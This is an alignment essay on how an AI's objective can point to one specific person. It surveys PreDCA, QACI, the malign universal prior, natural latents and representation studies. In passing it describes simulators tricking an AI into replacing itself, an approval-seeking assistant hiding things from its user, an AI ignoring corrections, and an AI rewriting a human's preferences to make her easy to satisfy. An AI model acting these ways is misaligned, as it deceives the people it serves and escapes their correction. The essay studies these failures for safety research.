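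Influence must also flow back from the person to the AI. The AI looks for agents whom its earliest actions have affected and whose behaviour has in turn affected it by some time *t*. The user is the precursor who meets this condition at the smallest *t*. A camera can't pick up everything in Alice's brain, so the return path carries less information than the screen does. Kosoy therefore also considered fixing *t* at a moment when only the user should qualify, and choosing whoever still qualifies under the highest information requirement.

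| | Could have prevented the AI | When the loop closes | In the combination of all human precursors | Nearest precursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer, at home | Yes | The next morning | Yes | No |
| Alice, at the keyboard | Yes | Within seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Alice's mother | Yes | That evening or later | Yes | No |
| Customer | Yes, if already alive | A week later | Yes | No |

The rule selects whoever is at the keyboard when the assistant first starts, whether or not the engineers meant that person. If Beth starts the assistant while Alice is parking the car, it will serve Beth from then on. The engineers only have to make sure the right person is there for the first startup, and locking the door to keep others out would help a lot. Kripke's account of names is similar in that an initial naming ceremony fixes what a name refers to.

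They also need the locked door to keep the AI from discarding the true hypothesis. In a later version, Kosoy has the AI treat everyone within a certain closeness as a possible user and discard any hypothesis that has several possible users or none. It will therefore discard the true one if the programmer is reading over Alice's shoulder. Kosoy's survey of her research programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), compares having a second agent in the room to the film *The Fly*, in which an insect gets into a scientist's teleportation machine and merges with him.

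The rule does nothing directly for the customer, so a company that wants its assistant to help whoever walks in has to rely on Alice wanting the customers to get their sofas.

### Why the AI gains nothing by changing Alice

If the assistant identifies Alice by a physical description, it might do better by growing an undemanding clone or injuring Alice's brain. PreDCA removes this incentive by using what Alice wanted before the AI could affect her. The clone isn't a precursor because she could not have prevented the AI from running. The injured Alice doesn't count either, because her condition exists only as a result of the AI's actions.

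*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* makes this explicit in a revised version of the proposal. The AI uses the same causal test to find when it begins to influence Alice. It then pursues the goals she had up to that point, but more effectively than she could. Kosoy calls this superimitation.

But Alice will keep changing after the AI starts. Kosoy answers that the AI has access to Alice's whole program, including how she would respond to things she has not yet seen. If she would give up the sofa on learning its price, the AI can take that into account. It is harder to say what the AI should do if she loses interest in sailing at sixty for no particular reason. Her program at noon might lead to that change after some sequences of experiences but not others, and the AI influences which experiences she has.

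The user may also be unable to correct the AI. Kosoy acknowledges that once the AI is confident it has identified its user, it will defer to her only as far as the wants it attributes to her require. If it has confused her with somebody else, it will give her protests no special weight. This is a serious disadvantage compared with the corrigible assistants that other researchers want.

### Locating a question and an answer

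In Tamsin Leake's QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), the AI looks for two files rather than a person. Before the AI starts, someone stores a question on a computer, and Alice works on it and saves an answer. The AI then has to work out what the answer file would have contained if the question had been different. The scheme identifies Alice only as whatever turned the question into the answer.

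Leake and Persson wrote this out as mathematics. They call a string of bits stored somewhere in the world a blob. To locate a blob *b*, they consider pairs of programs. The first program, *f*, splits a complete state of the world ω into the blob and everything else, τ. The second, *g*, puts the world back together with another blob *b*′ in its place:

*f*(ω) = (*b*, τ) and *f*(*g*(*b*′, τ)) = (*b*′, τ) for every *b*′ of the same length.

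Simple, fast pairs of programs get more weight, and so do pairs whose altered worlds share most of their past with the real one. Leake had noted that a question generated by a quantum process might make this easier. Under the many-worlds interpretation, the altered world would then be another branch where the process produced a different string.

The answer has to begin with a signature 2^31 bits long, or about 268 megabytes. A program designed to require a lot of computation generates the signature from the question and answer together. This seems meant to tie each answer to its own question, so that the AI doesn't mistake another string on the same disk for Alice's reply, though one reader could see no purpose for the signature.

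The order of events matters even more than the signature. An AI that had to satisfy whatever was in the answer file could fill everything within its reach with fake questions and answers that were easier to locate than the originals. Leake's earlier sketch therefore required the question to come before the answer and the answer before the AI. The formal version uses two large sets of observations, one recorded before the question existed and one recorded before the AI's launch but required to lie in the question's future. The search for the answer then favors the nearest later moment with a suitable blob, so it should select the original over a forgery made years afterwards.

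QACI avoids several of PreDCA's problems because it needs no definition of an agent, a human or a user. Leake and Persson also leave the physics open by allowing any universe that a general-purpose quantum computer could compute. But they specify even less about Alice than Kosoy does. If Beth borrowed the laptop that week, the AI will consult Beth. The AI also obtains only what Alice would have written in one week before it existed, which has to stand in for everything she wants afterwards.

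### An impostor in Alice's place

All three proposals rely on a search that prefers simple explanations. Christiano wants the shortest program that types like Alice, Kosoy's AI gives simpler hypotheses more probability, and QACI gives more weight to simpler ways of locating a blob. If the simplest explanation is false, the search may identify someone other than the intended human.

Christiano raised this danger before the 2012 proposal, in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011). He warned that if the universe follows short deterministic laws, the shortest specification of a person may amount to a description of the whole universe. An agent with far more computing power could also simulate the person's surroundings and control what she appears to do.

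Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops the argument in detail. AIXI favors simplicity by using the Solomonoff prior, which gives a program of *L* bits a weight of 2^(−*L*), however long it takes to run. Suppose you use it to predict what Alice types next. One program simulates Alice and the room around her. Another simulates the whole Earth, and a third simulates the universe from its beginning and then picks out her keyboard. The third may well be shorter than the second, because the early universe was simpler than a planet.

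A fourth program simulates another universe, with simpler laws, whose inhabitants simulate our universe. They have worked out that somebody here is using the Solomonoff prior to make important decisions, and they want to influence the result. So they predict Alice's typing correctly and write the predictions where a short program can read them.

Xu estimates that specifying such a universe could take very few bytes. Conway's Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a rule for reading one square might together take 16 bytes, or somewhere between 10 and 1,000, while the observations behind an important decision might contain a million. These figures are guesses, and the smallest is hard to take seriously, since nobody has shown a starting pattern of that size that leads to intelligent life. But the argument requires only one universe that is simple enough and has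 inhabitants who are interested in us.

The simulators' hypothesis can also use shorter bridge rules, Kosoy's term for the instructions that locate AIXI's input in the universe. AIXI predicts what its own camera records, so a normal hypothesis has to contain the laws of physics and a long set of instructions for finding that camera. The simulators can put their output somewhere much easier to describe. If this shortens their hypothesis by 100 bits, it becomes 2^100, or about 10^30, times as probable relative to the true one.

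They can then be accurate for years before lying once. Kosoy described to Filan how they might lead an AI to expect something wonderful if it replaces itself with a program they chose, and something horrible if it doesn't. If the AI does so and the wonderful thing doesn't happen, the hypothesis is refuted, but by then the AI has already replaced itself.

The simulators might not need to threaten an AI whose objective is to serve the cause of its code, because under the hypothesis that they are simulating it, they are that cause. They could have prevented the AI from running, and they control the computer where QACI's question is stored. The AI would then mistake them for Alice, and nothing it observed would suggest the mistake. The atoms-only agent believed in a giant computer because it had no other hypotheses, but an AI with every hypothesis available could come to the same belief because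 that hypothesis is shorter.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the story can't happen because no program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so the simulators can neither use it nor simulate anybody who does. A commenter replies that they don't need to, because understanding a process well enough to influence it usually takes much less computational power than running it. Xu considers the objection that rival simulators would cancel one another out, and answers that they could take turns exerting influence.

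The objection from uncomputability weakens the argument as applied to any AI that people could build, since such an AI won't search through all possible programs. The AI could still reason that powerful simulators probably exist and that it is probably in one of their simulations. The danger is clearest for proposals like these three, which include the preference for short programs in their definition of the human.

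### Kosoy's defences and a critic's doubts

Kosoy's first defence is to remove the bridge rules. Suppose somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black. For AIXI, "the laws of physics change when all the pixels are black" adds little complexity to a hypothesis, because pixels are AIXI's basic terms. For an AI that describes the universe first and then searches for its own code, the same idea is extremely complicated, because towels and cameras have no special role in physics. Simulators lose most of their advantage for the same reason.

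The second defence is Alice's close connection to the AI. A critic of PreDCA suggested that simulators could become the nearest precursor by reading the AI's output faster than the simulated Alice does and adjusting tiny details of the simulation in response. Kosoy replied that a convincing simulation has to compute Alice reading the screen and typing back, so she will still be close enough to qualify as a possible user. If the simulators also qualify, the AI finds two possible users and discards the hypothesis.

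That reply depends on the simulation containing a real Alice. To save effort, the simulators might include only a rough sketch of her, good enough to fool the AI but not to register as an agent. The simulators would then be the only possible users, and the hypothesis would pass. Kosoy accepts that this is the more worrying case. She suggests counting rough agents as users too. Alternatively, she hopes to show that any sketch good enough to fool the AI is an agent with similar goals. She hasn't proved that either solution works.

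Her third defence would cover both cases. She conjectures that two agents of the kind her theory describes will reach similar conclusions if they live in the same universe, start with similar beliefs and share most of their evidence. So if the AI concluded that it was in a simulation built to fool it, Alice would have to conclude the same about herself. An AI that acts on what Alice would believe is at least not betraying her. But the conjecture assumes that Alice reasons like one of these agents, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls that unclear.

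The critic also doubted the test for running programs. Suppose one program searches for a proof that a set of axioms is consistent, and another searches for a contradiction. If one search succeeds, the other must fail. A universe that runs only the first program would look different if the second had a different result, so the test detects both programs there. In the critic's more disturbing version, the second program simulates a room where a computer searches for a contradiction and a person gets an electric shock if it finds one. The program then outputs whether the person screamed. Would the test find a person in a universe that contains only a search through axioms?

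Kosoy answered that a real person leaves far more evidence than one bit. If the room exists, or a simulation of it is running, the universe depends on everything the person would think and do throughout the experiment, whereas if only the search is running, the universe depends on a single yes or no. This argument is convincing for Alice, who affects the world in many ways. It helps less with the rough sketch, where the question is how much of her has to be present.

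The critic's broadest complaint was that an AI has to search an enormous space of hypotheses, and no filter that people design will catch every malign one. Kosoy compared the problem to cryptography, where some protocols resist every attack within their assumptions even though the space of attacks is vast. The comparison shows that such a guarantee is possible in principle, but Kosoy's is still a conjecture. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy also considered an "atheist prior" that would rule out simulation hypotheses from the start, but thought it might be very difficult to construct.

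One of the critic's objections no longer applies. The original theory allowed an AI to want more programs to run but never fewer, so the AI could not share Alice's wish that some painful experience not happen. In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* a year after its publication, Kosoy called this restriction the strongest objection to the theory. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removed the restriction in April 2025 by redefining the bridge transform.

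The method for choosing a user has not had a comparable advance. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* renamed PreDCA and described it as informal, with most of the work on the underlying theory still to do. A later edit to the article renamed it again, to Computational Superimitation. QACI looks more complete, but Leake and Persson left question marks beside their rule for combining possible answers. They also had no formal way to verify that nobody forges the hard-to-compute signature inside the search. Neither proposal includes a practical algorithm for pursuing the goal it defines.

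### The cause of the diamond pictures

If an AI can find Alice by causal connection, the same method might seem to work for the diamond maximizer. The programmers could show the AI a thousand photographs of diamonds and tell it to make more of whatever caused them. As with Alice, the AI could revise its theory of physics and then investigate what had been in front of the lens.

But the photographs also have many causes, including a lamp, a photographer and the jeweller who cut the stones. Kosoy can narrow down the causes of an AI's code because Alice is an agent and because she and the AI affect each other within seconds. A diamond isn't an agent, and it doesn't respond to what appears on a screen. The programmers could vary the lamp, the camera and the photographer until the pictures had only the stones in common. But the stones would all be polished, so the AI might conclude that an uncut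 diamond doesn't count.

Even if the AI settles on the stones, it has only found a thousand existing objects. It still has to decide what would count as another diamond, which raises the questions about carbon-14 and lonsdaleite again. The AI doesn't have to generalize this way with Alice, because its target is that particular individual.

The restriction to the past doesn't work for a diamond maximizer either. Alice's assistant can ignore everyone it has altered or created, because it only needs to know what she wanted before it started. A diamond maximizer exists to create new diamonds, so it can't ignore what it creates. If its goal covers anything that would cause a camera to take pictures of diamonds, it can set up a printer in front of the camera.

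Causal connection therefore gives the diamond maximizer a lasting reference to some stones, which its original definition did not, but leaves most of its problem unsolved. The same method is enough to pick out Alice, provided that the AI has identified the right universe. Simulators could mislead either system. They would have to convince the maximizer that something they wanted was diamond, whereas Alice's assistant would obey them as soon as it mistook them for her.

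## Whether the concept of a person carries over between world models

Writing a causal link into the objective avoids the need for a rule that carries "Alice" from one world model to the next. According to premise 3, no reliable rule of this kind exists. But if any good world model has to contain people, the AI's new model will include something that corresponds to Alice, and reattaching her name to it may be easy.

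Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give some reasons to hope that concepts carry over between world models. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have worked out most of the things a word could refer to before they heard it. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. But two models can make exactly the same predictions and work quite differently inside, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell therefore looked for conditions under which a concept in one model is certain to have a counterpart in the other.

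### A guarantee of translation

Suppose some engineers and an AI have each built a model of the same environment. Both models predict two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as two photographs taken on different days. Each model explains the observations with a latent variable, which the model infers and nobody observes directly. Call the engineers' latent variable *L* and the AI's *N*.

The models agree on the observations if they give every possible pair of photographs the same probability:

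P_engineers(*X*₁, *X*₂) = P_AI(*X*₁, *X*₂)

A latent meets the mediation condition if it accounts for everything the photographs have in common. Once you know the latent, seeing one photograph doesn't help you predict the other:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *L*) = P(*X*₁ | *L*) × P(*X*₂ | *L*)

A latent meets the redundancy condition if each photograph reveals it without the other:

*H*(*L* | *X*₁) = 0 and *H*(*L* | *X*₂) = 0

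Here *H*(*L* | *X*₁) is the number of bits of information about *L* that somebody who has seen only the first photograph still lacks.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. You can measure the temperature in any small region, and once you know it, learning about the molecules in one corner gives you almost no further information about the molecules in another.

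Their theorem assumes that the models agree on the observations and that *L* and *N* both meet the mediation condition. Under these assumptions, the engineers can be sure that *N* determines *L*, whatever latent the AI uses, if and only if *L* is a natural latent. *N* determines *L* if anyone who knows the value of *N* could in principle work out the value of *L*.

A natural latent is safe because *N* must contain *L*. *N* meets the mediation condition, so it must contain everything the two photographs have in common. That includes *L*, because each photograph reveals *L* on its own.

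Nothing else is safe, because the AI could make the odd choice of using the first photograph itself as its latent, *N*. This choice meets the mediation condition, since someone who already has the first photograph can't learn anything more about it from the second. But *N* then determines *L* only if the first photograph reveals *L*. The AI could also have chosen the second photograph, so each photograph has to reveal *L*, which is the redundancy condition.

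Real concepts meet these conditions only roughly, so the theorem also covers approximations. If *N* leaves ε_med bits of what the photographs share unexplained, and each photograph leaves at most ε_red bits of *L* uncertain, then

*H*(*L* | *N*) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin of unknown bias. Somebody flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with a second batch of 1,000 flips. The two results almost always match unless the coin is nearly fair. On average, knowing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the other. The coin's bias explains everything the batches share, so anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result.

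### Two photographs of Alice

This illustration applies the theorem to Alice using invented figures, since Wentworth and Lorell do not apply it to individual people. Two photographs show the same person, who could be any of 8 billion people. *L* is that person's identity, which takes about 33 bits to specify.

Suppose that a single photograph identifies the person correctly 99.9% of the time, and that the errors are spread evenly over everybody else. The uncertainty that remains after seeing one photograph is

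−0.999 log₂ 0.999 − 0.001 log₂ 0.001 + 0.001 × 33 ≈ 0.04 bits.

This is small enough that redundancy nearly holds. If the AI's latent explains everything the photographs share, it leaves at most 0.09 bits of uncertainty about who is in them.

Mediation is harder to achieve. If Alice is wearing a red coat in the kitchen on Monday, she is more likely to be wearing it in the garden on Tuesday. Her haircut, her mood and the house in the background also link the two photographs, and knowing that both show Alice doesn't account for these links. The engineers could add the coat and the mood to *L*, but then each photograph would have to reveal those too, and a photograph taken from behind doesn't show her mood. Taking the photographs ten years apart would remove most of these links but would make her harder to recognise.

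So Alice's identity is not a natural latent, but the argument for safety doesn't require it to be one. It requires only that *L* is redundant and that *N* mediates, not that *L* mediates too. Any model that fully explains why the two photographs resemble each other must therefore contain the information about who is in them, along with information about the coat.

The theorem guarantees that there is a way to read Alice's identity off the AI's latent, but it doesn't provide one. It also doesn't imply that any single part of the AI's model stands for Alice, since her identity could be mixed up with her coat and her kitchen. The guarantee weakens if the AI's latent leaves something out. If the latent fails to explain 3 bits of the resemblance, enough to specify one coat out of eight, the bound on the uncertainty rises to 3.09 bits, roughly that of a choice between eight or nine people.

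Redundancy fails for twins. If Alice and her sister Beth look exactly alike in photographs, a picture of either leaves one full bit of uncertainty about which sister it shows. This barely affects the bound, which is an average over everyone who might be in the picture, because two people out of 8 billion add only about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits. An AI could therefore satisfy the theorem almost perfectly and still be unable to tell its principal from her sister. Only the coarser concept "Alice or Beth" carries over for this pair.

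Richer observations would help, since a short conversation distinguishes most twins. But if a machine made two copies of Alice, a conversation a minute later wouldn't distinguish them, because both would give the same answers.

A revolution in physics might break the agreement on observations, but this is less likely because the theorem only requires the models to agree about the two photographs. Quantum mechanics changed what physicists expected to see in experiments on atoms, but not in photographs of people. Even the atoms-only agent, with its giant computer, could predict the same photographs as its programmers, and something in its simulation would have to explain why the photographs match.

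Agreement can also fail without any new physics if the AI knows more than the engineers. If it has noticed early signs of an illness in Alice's face, its prediction of next year's photograph will differ from theirs. The theorem then doesn't apply, although it would be surprising if learning more about Alice made an AI lose its concept of her.

The theorem helps the diamond maximizer at least as much. From either of two small chips of the same diamond, you can learn how the atoms are arranged and how far apart they are. Once you know this, the vibrations in one chip give you almost no information about the vibrations in the other. The lattice doesn't change the way Alice's mood and coat do, so it comes closer to being a natural latent than her identity does. But the two chips also share a proportion of carbon-14, so a model that explains what they have in common will include it. The theorem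 doesn't settle whether the carbon-14 matters, so somebody still has to decide.

### Drawing a boundary around a moving body

Some researchers have used a version of the mediation condition to mark off an agent from its surroundings. A Markov blanket is a set of variables *B* that screens off the inside of something, *I*, from everything outside it, *E*:

P(*I*, *E* | *B*) = P(*I* | *B*) × P(*E* | *B*)

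The neuroscientist Karl Friston has used Markov blankets to represent the boundaries of agents. Alice's blanket might consist of her skin and sense organs, since the world affects her insides only through them. The definition doesn't mention atoms or cells, so an AI could look for blankets in a world model made of any basic parts.

Abram Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, argued that this approach fails for anything that moves unpredictably, and credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose each variable in a model describes one small region of space at one moment. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* gives the example of a grasshopper that may hop in one of two directions, depending on what it senses.

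Alice poses the same problem if she will go to the front door when the bell rings and into the garden when it doesn't. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables, so if it encloses both routes, it always includes some empty air. If it encloses only the places where she is certain to be, it no longer contains her once she stands up. Waiting to see which way she goes doesn't help, because a blanket is defined by the model's probabilities before anyone knows what happens.

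John Wentworth replied that a blanket can consist of quantities calculated from the regions, such as the temperature and light at the surface of Alice's skin, wherever her skin is. It doesn't have to be a fixed set of regions. Demski accepted this and marked the post "no longer endorsed".

The reply answers the mathematical objection, but it makes blankets less useful for finding Alice, because calculating the temperature of her skin requires locating her skin first. Wentworth granted that the simplest version of the idea lacked an account of where the agent is. Demski raised the further problem that once the blanket is no longer part of a network of causes and effects, it is harder to say which of its variables are inputs to the agent and which are outputs.

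*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* warns that writers on Markov blankets confuse a statistical tool for making inferences within a model with a physical boundary in the world. Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, adds that living things continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries, so organisms do not have stable blankets. A diamond would fit the description much better, since, as *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* observes, a rock has reasonably clear boundaries that last longer than those of most living beings. Markov blankets are therefore a poor way for an AI to find a person, though they may describe the person's boundary once the AI has found them.

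### Whether trained models share their concepts

A theorem about ideal reasoners may not describe the networks that people train. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images.

Their main test used 1,024 pictures with captions. A vision model represented each picture as a list of numbers, and a language model did the same with each caption. For each captioned picture, the researchers used these numbers to find the ten most similar pictures and the ten most similar captions, then measured how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

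Some measures of similarity also increase for reasons unrelated to shared concepts. Researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, so larger networks, which have more layers, are more likely to match by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the captions and measuring how much similarity remained between pictures and the wrong captions.

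They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models. After the correction, the correlation between a common measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) suspected that 1,024 pictures were too few. If the collection contains only one other car, it will be a car's nearest neighbour in both models, however differently they represent cars. In a collection of 15 million, the nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap among ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135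 to 0.008. The overlap between two vision models or two language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

The study also found that language models had stopped becoming more similar to vision models as they became more capable, at least when capability was measured with tests of reasoning and knowledge. But six language models closely matched one another even on fine differences within a category, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

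In these results, vision and language models agree about broad categories, so an AI that learned from images would probably share the concept of a person with one that learned from text. But the two kinds of model diverge on fine distinctions, and telling Alice from Beth requires a much finer one. The close agreement among language models is more encouraging, although they learn from much the same text.

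Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies conflict mainly because their tests differ in strength. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a collection of 15 million than in one of 1,024, so comparing them tests a finer distinction in the larger collection. This explains at least part of the fall in overlap that Koepke and colleagues found. Both teams report that the overlap is roughly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection.

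Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for chance matches can overcorrect. In one family of language models, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from features of the individual models, without comparing the models with each other. They regard overall convergence as an open question.

A further study, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), found agreement on a larger scale. It linked all the items in each model into a tree with the shortest total length, then compared the trees. But Shi and colleagues calculated that about 88% of the links two trees share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly repeats the earlier one.

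Models can be highly similar without having learned anything. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models with random settings scored 0.864 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, while trained models scored 0.612. Some of the resemblance between trained models therefore comes from their shared design.

All of these studies compare models that learned from human data at roughly the same stage of science, whereas Premise 3 is about a single AI that moves to an ontology nobody has thought of yet. This is the largest gap in the evidence. The studies make it more plausible that the concept of a person would survive such a move, but none of them includes one.

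### How language models represent particular people

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) examines whether mentions of the same person, place or organisation form a cluster inside each of five language models. To identify people correctly, a model has to recognise that "Obama" and "the former president" can refer to the same man, and that "Obama" can also refer to Michelle Obama.

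On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, the models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 when one name could refer to several things, and between 0.66 and 0.8 when one thing had several names. In the first layer of one model, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the American state were mixed together. By the eighth layer they were clearly separate, because the model had incorporated information from the rest of the sentence. The models did worse when the names for the same thing had little in common. One scored only 0.5 on Saski Baskonia, a Spanish basketball team also known as Taugrés.

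This is good evidence that language models keep track of individuals, but all the individuals were well known enough to be mentioned often in the data. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models what they knew about 4,685 people and things. A model got credit only for a specific, correct fact that it couldn't have guessed from the question.

| Who the question was about | Share of models that recognised them |
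|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, both famous AI researchers | 1.00 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 0.12 |
| Listed authors of the safety report on the model GPT-5 | 0.09 |
| Invented people | 0.02 or less |

If Alice is a private person, a new model will probably contain no more information about her than about somebody who doesn't exist, so her assistant will have to form its concept of her after the engineers install the model. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, found that this is possible in principle. They could recover the names of people and things from a model's internal states, including names that had not appeared in its training.

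The closest thing to a pointer in today's systems may be a model's representation of its user. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied this representation in three small language models. One copy of a model read a conversation. A small extra component compressed that copy's internal state into 128 numbers and added them to the state of a second copy, which had not seen the conversation. The researchers trained the component until the second copy answered multiple-choice questions about the user almost as the model did when it could read the conversation. The questions covered 13 attributes, such as gender, education and intentions.

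They then changed the 128 numbers to alter the model's representation of the user. In one model, this changed 78% of its answers about the chosen attribute, compared with 21% when they altered its full internal state in the usual way and 13% when they made random changes. The method is imprecise, because answers about the other attributes also changed 37% of the time. Changing a model's representation of what the user intended also changed how likely it was to answer the same harmful request.

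Researchers often conclude that a model represents something because they can predict it from the model's internal state, but it may be just as predictable from the text the model has read. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined four influential studies of this kind, including one on users' demographics, and found that some claims held up while the text largely explained others. The same doubt could apply where Holmov and colleagues read the user's attributes from the model, but much less where they change them, since editing merely predictable information wouldn't alter the model's behaviour.

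A more basic limitation is that 13 attributes describe a kind of person, not an individual. If Beth has her sister's education, manner and intentions, a model could represent the two women identically. Even a complete match inside two models would not settle whom either of them represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues this about similar internal structures in general. For example, the records of Alice's and Beth's faces in their two assistants are identical but represent different women.

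### Knowing whom we mean and serving her

People who consider the pointer problem solved can cite what AI assistants already do. If you ask a robot run by a language model to pass the butter, it picks up the butter on the table rather than fetching a different packet from the shop, although nobody has given it a definition of butter. If you tell it to help Alice, it will look for Alice, not for the atoms she consisted of at noon. So an AI that learns from human language doesn't need an objective that defines her by a physical description.

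The standard answer is that an AI can understand a request without having the goal of carrying it out as intended. Suppose the engineers train the assistant by rewarding it whenever somebody presses "approve" on Alice's phone. An accurate concept of Alice would help the assistant predict when she presses the button, and would let it describe her in detail if anyone asked whom it was supposed to serve. But it might have learned to pursue approvals rather than to serve Alice. Beth pressing the button would then satisfy its goal equally well, and it would have a reason to hide from Alice anything that might stop her pressing it.

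This answer shows that knowledge isn't enough, but not that training produces the wrong goal. A defender of today's methods could say that a model learns to follow instructions using concepts it already has, and that "help this person" may be easier to learn than "cause this button to register a press". The experiment by Holmov and colleagues offers some support, since the models' behaviour depended on their representation of the user. It also shows that their behaviour is only indirectly connected to the actual user. When the researchers edited that representation, the models treated the same request differently, even though the same person was asking.

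*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* takes a position between these two. It predicts that advanced AIs will share many of our concepts, partly because efficient concepts reflect the structure of the world and partly because every other component of an AI needs to read its world model in a consistent format. Researchers who learned that format could find the AI's concept of what a person wants and train the AI to pursue it, or they could keep only the world model and train a new decision-making component on top of it. Both approaches require someone to deliberately connect the goal to the concept.

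According to the essay, the evidence for such a tidy world model is mixed. In one experiment, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then described the tower as being in Rome, but it didn't mention the tower when the topic was Rome. If a model's knowledge of Alice is scattered in the same way, a goal attached to one part of it might miss the rest. Alice's wants are a further hidden variable, and a photograph reveals much less about them than about who she is.

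Premise 3 therefore looks too strong as a claim about concepts, since a capable AI will almost certainly keep some way of representing Alice. But the premise is about the AI's objective, and neither the theorem nor the experiments show that an objective defined using one model's concept of Alice will transfer to the next model's concept of her.

The engineers can test part of this without inspecting the model's internals. They could let Beth log in as Alice and then tell the assistant about the switch. An assistant that serves whoever is logged in would keep helping Beth, while one whose goal refers to Alice should stop and look for her. Stopping would be only weak evidence that the goal refers to Alice, because an assistant that pursues approval would also stop if it expected the engineers to approve.

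## What a person can do that a diamond cannot

An assistant that has lost track of Alice can ask for help, but a diamond maximizer can't. A maximizer that is unsure whether lonsdaleite counts as diamond can't get an answer from the stones. The assistant can ask Alice ahead of time whether it should take orders from Beth if Alice falls into a coma, and Alice can write down her answer.

Alice can also make decisions that would otherwise fall to the engineers. They have to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, but Alice can decide for herself whether the assistant should follow her body or her memories. For example, she could tell it that once she no longer recognises her own family, it should obey Beth, and that it should ignore any program that claims to be a copy of her.

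### Two women who both say "I am Alice"

The assistant must know which person Alice is before it can ask her anything. The diamond maximizer faced the same regress, since it had to find its programmers before it could ask them about carbon. If the assistant asks the wrong woman, she may say that she is Alice.

Suppose two women come to the front door and one of them is Alice. Judging by their faces and voices, the assistant gives the first woman a 90% chance of being Alice and the second a 10% chance. It asks each who she is, and each says "I am Alice". Both the real Alice and an impostor would say that, so the odds are still 9 to 1.

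Trusting each woman in proportion to those odds doesn't help either. The first woman puts the chance that she is Alice at 1, and the second puts that same chance at 0. The weighted average is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9,

which is where the assistant started. The same thing happens with any starting number, so an assistant that began with the wrong favourite would keep her.

The assistant could ask a better question. Suppose Alice once told it the name of her first boat, which she remembers 95% of the time and a stranger guesses 5% of the time. If only the first woman gets it right, the probability of that result is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 if she is Alice, and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 if the second woman is. The odds that the first woman is Alice rise from 9:1 to 3,249:1. If only the second woman gets it right, the assistant becomes 97.6% confident that she is Alice.

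So an assistant with a roughly correct pointer to Alice can sometimes repair it, as long as it knows enough about her to ask useful questions and recognise good answers. But the question about the boat worked only because the impostor didn't know the name. If she had read Alice's diary, both women would have answered correctly and the odds would have gone back to 9 to 1. The assistant also had to hear the name from Alice. If Beth had set it up and described her own boat, the question would have picked out Beth. The regress therefore ends at the setup, when the engineers can see who is in the room.

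A 90% chance that the first woman is Alice is good enough for making coffee but not for selling a house. Suppose the sale is worth 10 to Alice if she ordered it and −500 if the impostor did. At 90%, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 500 = −41, so the assistant should wait. Once the first woman has passed the boat test, the expected value rises to about 9.8. An assistant that cares about Alice therefore has its own reason to check before doing anything drastic.

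All of this works only if the objective refers to Alice. If it refers to Beth, no answer gives the assistant a reason to stop serving Beth, unless the objective also requires the assistant to accept corrections from someone.

That somebody could be Beth herself. If the assistant accepts corrections from whoever it serves, and Beth is honest, she can tell it that it should be working for her sister. A diamond maximizer that mistakes graphite for diamond can't get this kind of correction from the graphite.

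### Making Alice easier to please

An assistant whose goal is to do what Alice wants can succeed by giving her what she wants or by changing what she wants, which it can do by talking to her. A diamond maximizer doesn't have the second option, because diamonds don't want anything. If Alice wants to sail around Britain, the trip will take months to organise, whereas giving her a drug that leaves her content on the sofa would take an afternoon.

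*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models an AI that can override a human's preferences, for example with propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. The AI is nearly sure what the human wants, but it gives a small probability to the idea that whatever she pursues after being altered is what she really wants. Because the AI chooses the alteration, it can pick new wants that are very easy to satisfy and do little damage to the old ones.

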